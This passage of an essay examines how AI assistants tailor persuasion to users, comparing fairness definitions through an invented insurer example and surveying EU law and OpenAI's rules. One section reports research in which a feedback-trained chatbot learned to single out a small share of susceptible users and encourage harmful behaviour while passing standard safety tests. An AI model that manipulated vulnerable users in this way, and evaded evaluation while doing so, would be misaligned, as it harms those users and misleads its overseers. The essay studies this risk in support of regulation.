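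A person's old posts can help predict which arguments will change their mind. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They trained a system to search a person's old posts, write a profile from them, and predict which replies would work. For one Llama model, the profiles raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms) from 33% to 47%. For GPT-4o mini, the score rose only from 25% to 28%, and that model did worse with profiles made by older methods than with no profile.

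Park and colleagues also found that the useful facts about a person changed from post to post. That might be part of why fixed lists of demographics help so little. Knowing someone's party does little to help predict which argument on school uniforms will persuade them, but knowing something they once wrote about their own school might help a lot. The system only predicted reactions to replies that other people had already written. Testing whether it could persuade anyone would require letting it choose the replies.

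### Assistants that know the user over several days

A single conversation may also be too short to show what personalising does. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot kept no information between sessions, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a persona built from a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and habits.

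Most of the changes over the week came from repeated use. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on this than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation did affect how participants shared information and took advice, and these effects could differ between the two personalised versions. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which the researchers summarise, found that access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing or change users' social and emotional health, but did make users more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

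These results matter for a rule because the more users disclose, the more an assistant can tailor its arguments to them, though the same facts can also make its advice more useful. The chatbots in the five-day trial had no product to sell and no position to defend. In a pilot, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this before the main trial. The trial therefore shows only what a fairly careful assistant does with personal information. It also did not separate what participants had said about themselves from what the model inferred.

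### How a small average can hide harm to a few

Tailoring would produce the same average gain of 0.43 points if it moved every participant by 0.43 points or if it moved 2% of them by 21.5 points and nobody else at all. A pooled average can't distinguish these cases, though the first is trivial and the second could be serious for the people affected. Small experiments can't either, because 2% of the 150 people who debated GPT-4 with personal data is three people.

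For political opinions, an even spread of effects across people is more plausible. Hackenburg and Margetts cite a body of research finding that political messages sway different demographic groups in broadly similar ways. In their own data, the effect of tailoring did not differ by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion. However, the tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people. The age difference is worth following up, but with six comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm.

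We can learn little from this evidence about people who turn to a chatbot in distress, and there is reason to expect chatbots to treat them unevenly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the 2024 paper in which models learned to sort users by favourite colour, shows how training produces this unevenness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model to favour the kinds of replies that users approved, collected new conversations, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

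In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Susceptible users rewarded it for encouraging them, and the others did not. Each user's background text contained hints about their character, for example that they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

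As a simplified example, suppose that two of 100 users approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of honest advice. A chatbot that is always honest gets 98 approvals, and one that always encourages gets two. A chatbot that can tell the users apart gets all 100 by giving each user the kind of response they approve of.

The hints about these simulated users' characters were probably plainer than anything a real person would type. The model also did much more than select among true arguments. In a different setting, where users asked for advice about trying something harmful, it did learn a form of selection by leaving out the bad consequences. But in that setting the researchers had made every user's feedback exploitable. They argue only that such feedback is realistic for some minority of users, and that a small minority is enough.

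Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reliably catch the problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before training, and sometimes better. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the manipulation but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, though in some cases the trained model learned subtler manipulation instead.

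Sampling conversations at random has a similar weakness. If a chatbot mistreats all of the susceptible 2% of users and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no mistreatment, and will typically see two cases that look like isolated mistakes. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations with susceptible users and 50 with other users will find mistreatment in every conversation with a susceptible user and in none of the others.

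## Choosing the definition of invariance

The insurer's policy H responds only to the age of the house. Whether it breaks an invariance rule depends on whom the rule compares. The rule could compare all anxious customers with all calm ones, or only those who live in the same kind of house. It could also compare an anxious customer with the same customer if she were calm. Each comparison has its own formal definition, and a fairly ordinary policy can satisfy one definition and violate another.

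For an assistant that gives advice, it is usually best to start by comparing people in the same relevant circumstances. Comparing a user with an imagined calm version of themselves is harder, but it reveals some tailoring that the simpler comparisons miss.

### Equal shares

Equal shares requires each group to get each kind of argument at the same overall rate. With $M$ for the message a user gets and $A$ for the attribute,

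$$P(M = m \mid A = a) = P(M = m \mid A = a')$$

for every message $m$ and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$. Papers on fairness mostly call this demographic parity or statistical parity. Policy T fails it, with 0.90 for anxious customers against 0.50 for calm ones, a gap of 0.40. Policy H fails too. Of the 50 anxious customers, 30 live in old houses and hear risk first with probability 0.9, and 20 live in new ones and hear it first with probability 0.4, which averages to 0.70. The same sum for the calm customers gives 0.50.

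Adjusting H's two percentages doesn't help much. Suppose the assistant leads with risk with probability $p$ in old houses and $q$ in new ones. Then it leads with risk for a share $0.6p + 0.4q$ of anxious customers and $0.2p + 0.8q$ of calm ones, a gap of $0.4(p - q)$. The gap disappears only when $p = q$, so a policy that ignores temperament can reach equal shares here only by ignoring the house as well. To equalize the shares while still responding to the house, the insurer would have to treat anxious and calm customers in identical houses differently.

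Equal shares also permits some policies that few people would defend. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes "subset targeting", in which an advertiser shows a product to people in one group who are likely to want it and to people in another group who almost certainly won't. Both groups see the advertisement equally often.

The insurer could do something similar. Under a hypothetical policy E, the assistant treats calm customers as H does, but it leads with risk for only 20% of anxious customers in old houses and for 95% of those in new ones. Policy E passes the equal-shares test because calm and anxious customers each hear risk first 50% of the time. But anxious customers with sound pipes usually get the frightening argument, while those with old pipes mostly hear that the cover isn't worth the money.

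### Conditional invariance

Conditional invariance applies the same comparison only to users who share the permitted features $X$. It is the simplest form of the rule, $\pi(m \mid r, x, a) = \pi(m \mid r, x, a')$. When $X$ is the age of the house, H satisfies it, but T and E do not. E violates it by 0.70 in old houses and 0.55 in new ones.

How well the definition works depends on the choice of $X$. If the insurer persuades the regulator to count "uses worried language" as a permitted feature, the assistant can tailor to anxiety almost as freely as before. Even a legitimate feature can be abused to some extent. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows different loan advertisements to people with high and low credit scores. If most members of a minority have low scores, the lender can drive them away by making the advertisement for low scorers hostile. Similarly, the insurer could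 write a needlessly alarming risk argument for the 40 customers with old houses, 30 of whom are anxious.

### Similar people, similar distributions

Individual fairness, the definition that Dwork and colleagues propose, replaces the groups with pairs of people. For each task, someone supplies a distance $d(u, v)$ between 0 and 1, which is small when users $u$ and $v$ are alike in the ways that matter. The system must then satisfy

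$$D(\pi_u, \pi_v) \le d(u, v),$$

where $\pi_u$ is the distribution of messages for user $u$ and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice for $D$ is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For an anxious and a calm customer under policy T, it is half of $|0.9 - 0.5| + |0.1 - 0.5|$, or 0.40.

Suppose the regulator sets the distance between two customers at zero if they live in the same kind of house and at 0.5 otherwise. T fails because it treats customers at distance zero differently. H passes because its distributions for old and new houses are 0.5 apart, which is exactly the limit.

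Conditional invariance is the special case in which the distance between two people is zero if they have the same permitted features and one otherwise. It lets the assistant treat a 40-year-old house and a 41-year-old house in opposite ways. A finer distance that grows with the difference in age would prevent that.

Dwork and colleagues also show that the largest gap their rule can leave between groups is the "earthmover distance", the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. Among the insurer's customers, 60% of the anxious and 20% of the calm live in old houses. Matching the two groups means moving 40% of one group a distance of 0.5, an average of 0.20 across the group. H's gap is also 0.20, so it is the largest this rule permits.

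The difficulty is choosing the distance. According to lecture slides from Duke University, any system, however biased, counts as fair under some distance. A distance of 0.4 between anxious and calm customers would be enough for policy T to pass. Dwork and colleagues accept that justifying the distance is among the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the distance to be public and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. If it were public, an insurer would have to argue openly that anxious people need different arguments.

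### How much difference to tolerate

No real system will match its probabilities exactly across users, so a usable rule needs a tolerance. The obvious one is a cap on total variation distance. A cap of, say, 0.05 means that for any set of messages, the chances that two users get a message from that set differ by at most five percentage points.

Such a cap does little to restrict rare messages. Suppose the assistant opens with a true and very upsetting story about a family that lost everything to a burst pipe for 2% of anxious customers and 0.1% of calm ones. If it otherwise treats the groups alike, the distance is about 0.02, well inside the cap. Yet with equal numbers of anxious and calm customers, about 95% of the people who get the story are anxious.

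The alternative is to cap the ratio of the probabilities:

$$\pi(m \mid r, x, a) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \pi(m \mid r, x, a')$$

for every message and in both directions. This has the same form as differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing anyone in the data. There, changing one person's record may multiply the probability of any published answer by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Dwork and colleagues show that their definition includes differential privacy as a special case. For the upsetting story the ratio is 20, which any sensible cap would forbid. For policy T it is 5, because cost comes first for 50% of calm customers and 10% of anxious ones.

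A cap on ratios also limits total variation distance, to at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$. If no ratio exceeds 1.1, the distance can't exceed about 0.09. But a small distance doesn't guarantee small ratios, as the upsetting story shows. The drawback of a ratio cap is its strictness, since a message that only anxious customers ever see breaks the rule even if it appears once in a million conversations.

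Dwork and colleagues prove that neither kind of gap can grow when a later step rewrites the chosen message without using information about the user. So a company can control the choice of argument and leave the phrasing to a component that has no information about the customer. But small gaps compound over a conversation. If the maximum ratio is 1.1 at each turn, the probability of a particular sequence of seven arguments can differ between two users by a factor of almost two. The rule therefore has to specify whether $m$ is one reply or the whole conversation.

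### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a person with herself. Their definition needs a causal model, which is a set of equations giving each variable as the result of its causes and of background factors that nobody observes directly. The requirement is

$$P(M_{A \leftarrow a} = m \mid X = x, A = a) = P(M_{A \leftarrow a'} = m \mid X = x, A = a),$$

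where $M_{A \leftarrow a'}$ is the message this user would have got if her attribute had been $a'$, and $X$ now covers everything else observed about her. Both sides concern the same real person, with features $x$ and attribute $a$. In conditional invariance, the right-hand side concerns other people.

Consider another invented policy, Q, which responds to the number of safety questions a customer asks. It leads with risk for 90% of customers who ask at least four and for 40% of the rest. In the causal model, each customer has a natural curiosity of between one and five questions, all equally likely whatever the customer's temperament or house, and anxiety adds two more. An anxious customer has asked five questions. The calculation for her has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

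1. Infer the background factors from what is known. She asked five questions and anxiety accounts for two, so her natural curiosity is three.
2. Change the attribute. Set her temperament to calm and leave her curiosity alone.
3. Recompute everything that follows. She would have asked three questions, so the assistant would have led with risk with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9.

Policy Q fails, because anxiety changes the questions and the questions change the argument.

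For H, the same steps give a different result if living in an old house makes people anxious. Changing the customer's temperament then doesn't change her house, so the assistant's probabilities stay the same. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a policy is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the attribute doesn't influence, directly or indirectly.

The two policies look much the same by the other measures. Q leads with risk for 80% of anxious customers and 60% of calm ones, the same gap of 0.20 as H. Each policy also satisfies conditional invariance if its input counts as the permitted feature. Only the counterfactual definition distinguishes a policy whose input is a cause of anxiety from one whose input is a symptom of it.

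The insurer could fix Q by subtracting two questions from every anxious customer's count before applying the threshold. Each group then hears about risk first 60% of the time, and the policy becomes counterfactually fair. But the policy now depends on the customer's temperament, so it treats an anxious customer and a calm one differently when both asked five questions.

| Policy | Anxious / calm, risk first | Equal shares | Conditional invariance | Counterfactual fairness |
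|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (temperament) | 0.90 / 0.50 | fails | fails, given the house | fails |
| H (house) | 0.70 / 0.50 | fails | meets, given the house | meets, if old houses cause anxiety |
| E (balanced totals) | 0.50 / 0.50 | meets | fails, given the house | fails, if old houses cause anxiety |
| Q (questions) | 0.80 / 0.60 | fails | meets, given the questions | fails |
| Q, corrected | 0.60 / 0.60 | meets | fails, given the questions | meets |

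The corrected policy works only because anxiety adds exactly two questions for everyone in this model. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that when all the variables are discrete, in almost every causal model the only policies that qualify are those that use nothing the attribute influences. In such a model, if anxiety affects all the inputs, the assistant has to give everyone the same mix.

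The verdict on H is also uncertain. Anxious people may stay in old houses because they dread moving, in which case the house would be an effect of anxiety and H would fail. The counts of 30, 20, 10 and 40 customers fit both explanations equally well. More generally, Álvarez (2026) argues in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two parties with different causal models can disagree about how far one system violates one criterion. A counterfactual rule that doesn't specify its causal model therefore doesn't settle whether a system complies.

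Even with the model settled, a policy can pass while using other traits to guess the protected one. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2026) describes an employer who must not discriminate against people who will later take parental leave. Future leave has no effect on an application written today, so every policy based on applications is counterfactually fair, including one that uses age and gender to guess who will take leave. The insurer could likewise use old houses only to guess who worries, without caring about the pipes, and it would pass with the same percentages as H.

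Jørgensen and colleagues propose examining the system's goal instead. This requires first listing the essential features, those that would be a legitimate basis for the decision. The goal is unfair if a system given those features could score higher if it were also given the protected attribute. Suppose that, whatever the house, leading with risk sells cover to 30% of anxious customers and 10% of calm ones, while leading with cost sells it to 20% of either. An assistant given only the house can make at most 22 sales per 100 customers, but one also given their temperaments can make 25. A sales target therefore rewards the assistant for working out who is anxious, which is worth knowing even if its current policy passes.

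### Versions for text and for ranked lists

An assistant reads text, and customers' feelings show in how they write. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for systems of this kind. Write $X(z)$ for the text that would exist if some factor $Z$ had the value $z$, with all else fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

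$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, apart from cases with probability zero. For the insurer, $X$ is the customer's message, $Z$ is her temperament and $f$ gives the probability of leading with risk. The message she would have written in a calm mood has to produce the same probability. Fawkes and Evans show that for functions of the observed inputs, this is equivalent to the definition of Kusner and colleagues.

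Nobody can observe the message she didn't write, so Veitch and colleagues looked for patterns that invariance would leave in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text affects the outcome being predicted or the outcome affects the text. The text of a product review affects how many readers vote it helpful. A system that predicts those votes and is invariant to the review's sentiment must therefore predict "helpful" for equal shares of positive and negative reviews, provided that the way the data were collected didn't link sentiment to votes. With film reviews, the star rating shapes the text, so the shares must be equal among reviews with the same rating. Fairness researchers call this second pattern equalized odds. The insurer can make little use of it, because no record exists of which argument each customer ought to have heard.

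These patterns can expose a violation, but they can't show that a system complies. Fawkes and Evans give a simple demonstration. Suppose half of the anxious customers and half of the calm ones are shown the argument about risk first. The totals would be the same whether a change in temperament would change the first argument for nobody or for everybody, with as many people switching one way as the other. An auditor of an AI system can learn more than this, because she can give the assistant an edited message and see how it responds. But she has to guess how the customer would have written the message with a different temperament.

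*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to recommender systems, which output a ranked list. The rule requires the probability of every possible list to stay the same when the user's sensitive features change and the features that don't depend on them stay fixed. This is demanding because a feed that shows five of ten arguments in order has 30,240 possible lists, and the rule applies to all of them. But it does deal with slanting by order, which a count of the arguments shown would miss and which is the main method of the models in *JANUS*.

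Most recommenders learn from a user's history of clicks or purchases, which the sensitive features have already influenced. Li and colleagues therefore train the system's internal summary of each user to carry no information about those features. This training aims for statistical independence, but Fawkes and Evans's result implies that independence alone doesn't establish the counterfactual property that Li and colleagues define.

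### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to equal shares?

If equal shares across groups guaranteed counterfactual fairness, regulators could compare the shares without using causal models. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are nearly equivalent. They first show that counterfactual fairness implies equal shares, assuming that the background factors have the same distribution in every group. If changing the attribute doesn't affect anyone's chances, and the groups are alike in everything else that matters, then the average chance must be the same in every group.

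This step is sound in some cases. The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* had already given conditions under which equal shares follows. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the implication for a model of university admissions with no confounding, meaning no hidden common cause behind the variables. The implication can fail without this assumption. If old houses cause anxiety, anxious customers are more likely than others to live in them, so the groups differ in background. H is then counterfactually fair even though its shares are 0.70 and 0.50.

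The argument goes wrong in the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter take any policy with equal shares and declare its output to be the hidden background factor. A second policy then outputs that factor. Changing the attribute doesn't change the factor, so the second policy's output stays the same and the policy counts as counterfactually fair.

Silva (2024), who proposed counterfactual fairness with three others, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number a background factor doesn't make it a fact about the person. Policy E, for example, has equal shares, so the construction would certify it. But if old houses cause anxiety, an anxious customer in a new house hears about risk first with probability 0.95, and the probability would have been 0.40 had she been calm.

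Silva's own counterexample is subtler. Suppose the insurer scores how worried each message sounds, ranks anxious and calm customers separately, and leads with risk for the top half of each group, so the shares are equal by design. An anxious customer who ranks high in her group may not have ranked high among the calm customers if she had been calm. That depends on how closely her anxious writing tracks her calm writing. Nobody can observe both for the same person under the same conditions, so data on customers can't settle whether the policy is counterfactually fair.

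Rosenblatt and Witter also ran an experiment on law school data, in which two simple equal-shares algorithms beat three counterfactual ones on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objects that one of the three only hid the protected attributes, the approach counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

Silva has the stronger argument about what follows from what. Rosenblatt and Witter do say that their construction uses a causal model of their own choosing, which makes the theorem much narrower than their title suggests. If a regulator lets a company pick its causal model after designing its policy, the company can make nearly any equal-shares policy pass. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still repeats the claim of equivalence as an established result and counts it against counterfactual fairness.

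*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a more useful link. It studies a model in which a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, is independent of the protected attribute and can be worked out from the observed features. It shows that counterfactual fairness in this model amounts to equal shares *among people with the same hidden trait*, which is conditional invariance with the hidden trait as the permitted feature. Equal shares overall is therefore necessary for counterfactual fairness but not sufficient.

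Their result depends on how they handle luck. When they imagine the student with a different gender, they keep her ability (the hidden trait) the same but redraw chance events, such as a noisy neighbour on the night of the homework. With this convention, rule-makers who can agree on the hidden trait and how to estimate it need no further causal model to check compliance.

### Does the imagined change make sense?

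Some critics think the counterfactual question is confused, at least for traits like race. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) discusses the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's version of this objection. Tests for discrimination usually compare two people who match in everything except skin colour. She argues that race shapes every other part of a person's life, so this comparison misses most of what race is. Rosenblatt and Witter cite a related objection by Kasirzadeh and Smart, who argue that some social categories may not allow this kind of imaginary change at all.

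Alvarez and Ruggieri answer by changing the comparison. In their example, a university denies tenure to Clara, who has published 12 papers, and grants it to Vincent, who has 18. Mike seems the natural person to compare with Clara because he also has 12 papers, and her complaint fails on that comparison because he didn't get tenure either. But Clara is a mother, and motherhood tends to reduce the number of papers women in academia publish. If it reduced hers by about six, Vincent is the better match. Alvarez and Ruggieri call Mike the "all else equal" comparator and Vincent the one "with the appropriate adjustments". The third step of the counterfactual calculation makes this adjustment. People often skip that step, and *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that switching a loan applicant's gender without changing the rest of the record makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable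 from individual fairness.

This answers Kohler-Hausmann's complaint about matching people on everything else, but not the deeper objection. Someone who doubts that "Clara as a man" refers to anyone in particular will doubt it just as much after the adjustment. Silva replies to the deeper objection, briefly and impatiently, that even if race is a bundle of many things, it doesn't follow that no part of the bundle can be a cause.

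For an AI adviser, the objection often has less force. Anxiety comes and goes, so we can easily imagine the same customer calm. With race, sex or a lifelong disability, a rule-maker can avoid the objection by regulating how the system responds to signs of the trait in its input, such as the name at the top of a message or a sentence that mentions a disability. Changing these is a well-defined edit. Such a rule is narrower, since it leaves out the effects of race on the rest of the message, but its requirements are clear.

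### Which definition suits arguments

Researchers designed most of these definitions for decisions such as loans and university places, where one outcome is plainly better and may not be available to everyone. But hearing about burst pipes is neither a reward nor a penalty, and the insurer can give everyone both arguments. A gap between groups in the arguments they see is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong than a gap in lending would be.

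The equal-shares definition makes most sense where the worry is that whole groups never see certain arguments, as when a feed shows known Republicans only Republican-leaning articles. No difference in the readers' practical situations justifies showing them different articles, and an auditor needs only totals for each group. The definition is usually a poor fit for an adviser, because people in different situations need to hear different things.

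Conditional invariance matches what people expect of an honest adviser, who responds to the facts of the case and not to how nervous the client is. It also needs no causal model. Most disputes will be over which features to permit, but the public can follow those disputes. Individual fairness is worth the extra effort where the relevant facts come in degrees, such as the age of a house or the size of a debt.

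Counterfactual fairness comes closest to the actual complaint, which is that the customer heard this argument *because* she was anxious. It also covers signs of anxiety that a list of permitted features might let through, such as the number of questions she asks. But in conversation it could oddly require an assistant to ignore questions that a customer asked because she was anxious. A bank can ignore a feature that an applicant's race has influenced without denying her anything she asked for, but an assistant that ignores two of a worried customer's five safety questions has failed to answer her. The sensible course is to treat her questions as part of the request $r$, answer all of them, and apply the rule only to the arguments that the assistant volunteers. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which allow the attribute to act through some routes and not others, can express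 this formally.

A rule-maker could adopt conditional invariance with a short list of permitted features and apply a counterfactual test to each candidate, asking whether the feature would have been different if the customer had been calm. The age of the house probably passes, and worried language doesn't. A feature that fails would need a separate justification. A cap on total variation distance is enough for routine arguments. The most alarming arguments need a cap on ratios, because a company can aim them at a few frightened people without moving the averages.

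## Which attributes to cover, and why hiding them is not enough

Every definition of invariance leaves the attribute $a$ unspecified, so a rule-maker has to choose which attributes to cover. She could choose traits that the law already protects, such as race and religion, psychological traits that a system infers, such as a tendency to worry, or temporary states such as distress. Then she has to decide how to keep the attribute from influencing what people see. Most laws and company policies forbid the system to use the attribute as an input, which fairness researchers call unawareness. This often fails because the system's other information about a person tends to reveal the attribute.

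### Race, temperament or a bad day

Protected traits are the easiest attributes to write into a rule because legislators have already debated which traits to protect, most of the traits change slowly, and people can usually say which group they belong to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists "special categories" of data that include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation.

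That list is a poor guide to who is easy to influence, though, because it leaves out age, sex and being short of money. A rule limited to protected traits would also prevent little manipulation, since personal data, much of it demographic, added only about half a point to persuasion in the largest experiment. Such a rule is still worth having because it could stop a feed from hiding one side of politics from some readers, or well-paid jobs from women.

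Psychological traits are closer to the complaint against the insurer's assistant, and matching messages to personality has appeared more effective than matching them to demographics. But these traits are hard to measure. Two questionnaires can give different results about whether someone is anxious, and a company can truthfully say that it never measured anxiety. The list of traits also has no natural end, so a rule that names anxiety would still miss loneliness, impulsiveness and deference to experts.

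Steering probably does the most damage when it targets temporary states. Mondaq's *European Commission Consults On Digital Fairness Act* lists advertising that exploits personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states among the main problems identified in the Commission's review of consumer law. The law firm Osborne Clarke separates this kind of individual vulnerability from the use of sensitive data, and a law can easily cover one and miss the other. Temporary states also suit a counterfactual test, since it's easy to imagine the same customer calm.

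But a user's state may last only twenty minutes, and a decent adviser responds to some states. For example, a customer who can't think straight may need a shorter answer, and one with no money should hear that the refund is worth more than the voucher.

IAB Europe, the advertising industry's trade association, raises another objection. It argues that companies would have to process sensitive data about health or finances to detect such vulnerabilities, which they can't lawfully do without explicit consent, and that the result would be a de facto ban on personalised advertising. The association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument has some force against a rule that requires companies to find distressed people and spare them certain advertisements. It has less force against an invariance rule, which only requires that distress make no difference to which advertisements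 people see. A company can largely meet that requirement by choosing advertisements based on the page someone is reading, without learning how the reader feels. If it personalises them based on behaviour, however, it needs to know who was distressed to check that distress makes no difference.

A sensible rule for an adviser would cover the protected traits, plus distress and financial strain where they aren't relevant to the advice. It could also forbid the system to use any estimate of the user's character when choosing which arguments to volunteer, so that the rule needn't list every personality trait.

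### Laws that withhold the attribute

The EU relies heavily on unawareness. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms, restricts advertising based on profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Article 26(3) bans such advertising when it uses the GDPR's special categories of data, and Article 28(2) bans all of it when the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor.

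The first ban applies even if the user consents. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that the ban applies even when the GDPR would allow the platform to process the data.

Article 26(3) bans a platform from using its record of a user's religion but lets it use the rest of the profile, including whatever correlates with religion. The ban in Article 28(2) covers the whole profile, so the platform has much less to infer from, but it has to know who is under 18.

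Regulation 2024/900 added stricter conditions for political advertising from October 2025. An advertiser may target people online only with data those people supplied themselves, and only if they consented specifically to its use for political advertising. This regulation, too, forbids profiling with the special categories. Google and Meta responded by announcing that they would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Users of those services are now treated alike because none of them see paid political arguments. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by taking something from some people without giving anyone more. The platforms can still use personal data to rank unpaid political posts, since the regulation concerns advertising.

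### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would extend the DSA's two bans beyond platforms to traders in general. Its explanatory memorandum lists "online profiling, especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes" among the practices it responds to. Parliament and the member states could still change the proposal.

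According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 would ban traders from using profiling to target advertisements if they use special-category data or know "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Platforms already subject to the DSA's bans would be exempt. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the recitals count product rankings, recommendations and promotional content suggestions as advertising. On that reading, the ban might well cover a chat assistant that recommends insurance sold by its owner.

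Even so, Article 12 probably wouldn't apply to policy T, under which the insurer's assistant mentions burst pipes first to anxious customers. The customer is an adult, and ordinary nervousness is not obviously health data. *Companies risk fines of 6% global turnover for unfair digital trade practices*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, described a leaked draft that would ban personalised advertising aimed at children "or vulnerable consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment also favoured a general ban on exploiting vulnerability, and that Article 12 doesn't contain one.

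Article 13, which concerns prices, does cover vulnerability. It would forbid profiling-based prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows that the customer is vulnerable. So the insurer could violate Article 13 by charging the anxious customer more, but neither of these two articles would stop it from picking the true argument most likely to frighten her into buying. A regulator could try the proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces or its general test of unfair practices, but either would require showing that the assistant manipulated or distorted her decision, which an invariance rule is supposed to make unnecessary.

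Existing data protection law may apply to some chat assistants sooner. *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Cologne court, relying on the GDPR's article on special categories of personal data, barred Snap from using what people told its chatbot to target advertisements. People tell chatbots about their health and love lives, so a company that mines the conversations for advertising will collect sensitive data even if it doesn't intend to.

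### Feeds without a profile

Another way to withhold attributes is to offer a feed that doesn't use them. In August 2026 a US judge approved a consent decree between Meta and 29 state attorneys general over harm to young users. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, the decree lets teenagers in participating states choose a feed that shows their connections' posts in chronological order. An independent auditor will evaluate how Meta carries out the settlement.

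A chronological feed satisfies conditional invariance if a user's list of connections counts as a permitted feature, because two teenagers with the same connections get the same posts in the same order. But it is far from giving equal shares, because friends tend to resemble each other. A teenager with conservative friends will see mostly conservative posts, and one whose friends are all dieting will see a lot about dieting.

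The feed is also optional, and many teenagers will presumably keep their current one. The Social Democrats in the European Parliament want non-personalised recommendations to be the default for everyone, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. Where platforms offer this choice under the DSA, the EDPB says they must present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one. While someone uses the unprofiled option, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them.

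### OpenAI's rule on targeted political content

AI companies have also written rules. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". The February 2025 edition had a more specific instruction, listed by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views." That edition allowed persuasive political writing for a broad audience but not writing that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also bind its customers, and the version to check for the political rule is the one that took effect on 20 November 2026.

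OpenAI's enforcement has been patchy. Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*, a Turkish report on the US midterm campaigns, describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote fundraising messages aimed at mothers for a candidate in late July and early August but later refused the same request. Two congressional candidates had declared in their campaign finance filings that they paid for ChatGPT to make advertisements, a use OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI has more control over its own advertising business, and Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that this business would carry no political advertisements in the 2026 cycle.

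Even if the restriction on targeted writing were perfectly enforced, a campaign that can't ask for a message to mothers could ask for one about school lunches and send it to mothers. The restriction also concerns what a campaign gets the model to write for other people, so enforcing it wouldn't necessarily reveal whether ChatGPT itself was giving different arguments to the mothers and the childless people who talk to it.

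### How a hidden attribute gets back in

Suppose the insurer deletes the anxious/calm label and lets its assistant see only whether a customer's message contains worried wording. In this invented case, 80% of anxious customers write that way and 10% of calm ones do. The assistant leads with risk for 90% of customers who use worried wording and 50% of those who don't. Anxious customers then hear about risk first with probability

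$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82,$$

and for calm customers the same sum gives 0.54. The gap was 40 percentage points when the assistant could see the label, and now it is 28. Deleting the label removed less than a third of it.

Worried wording is a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. The gap that a yes-or-no proxy creates between groups equals the difference in how often the groups show it, multiplied by how strongly the system responds to it, which here is $0.7 \times 0.4$. A company can therefore shrink the gap by removing the proxy from the system's inputs or by making the system respond to it less.

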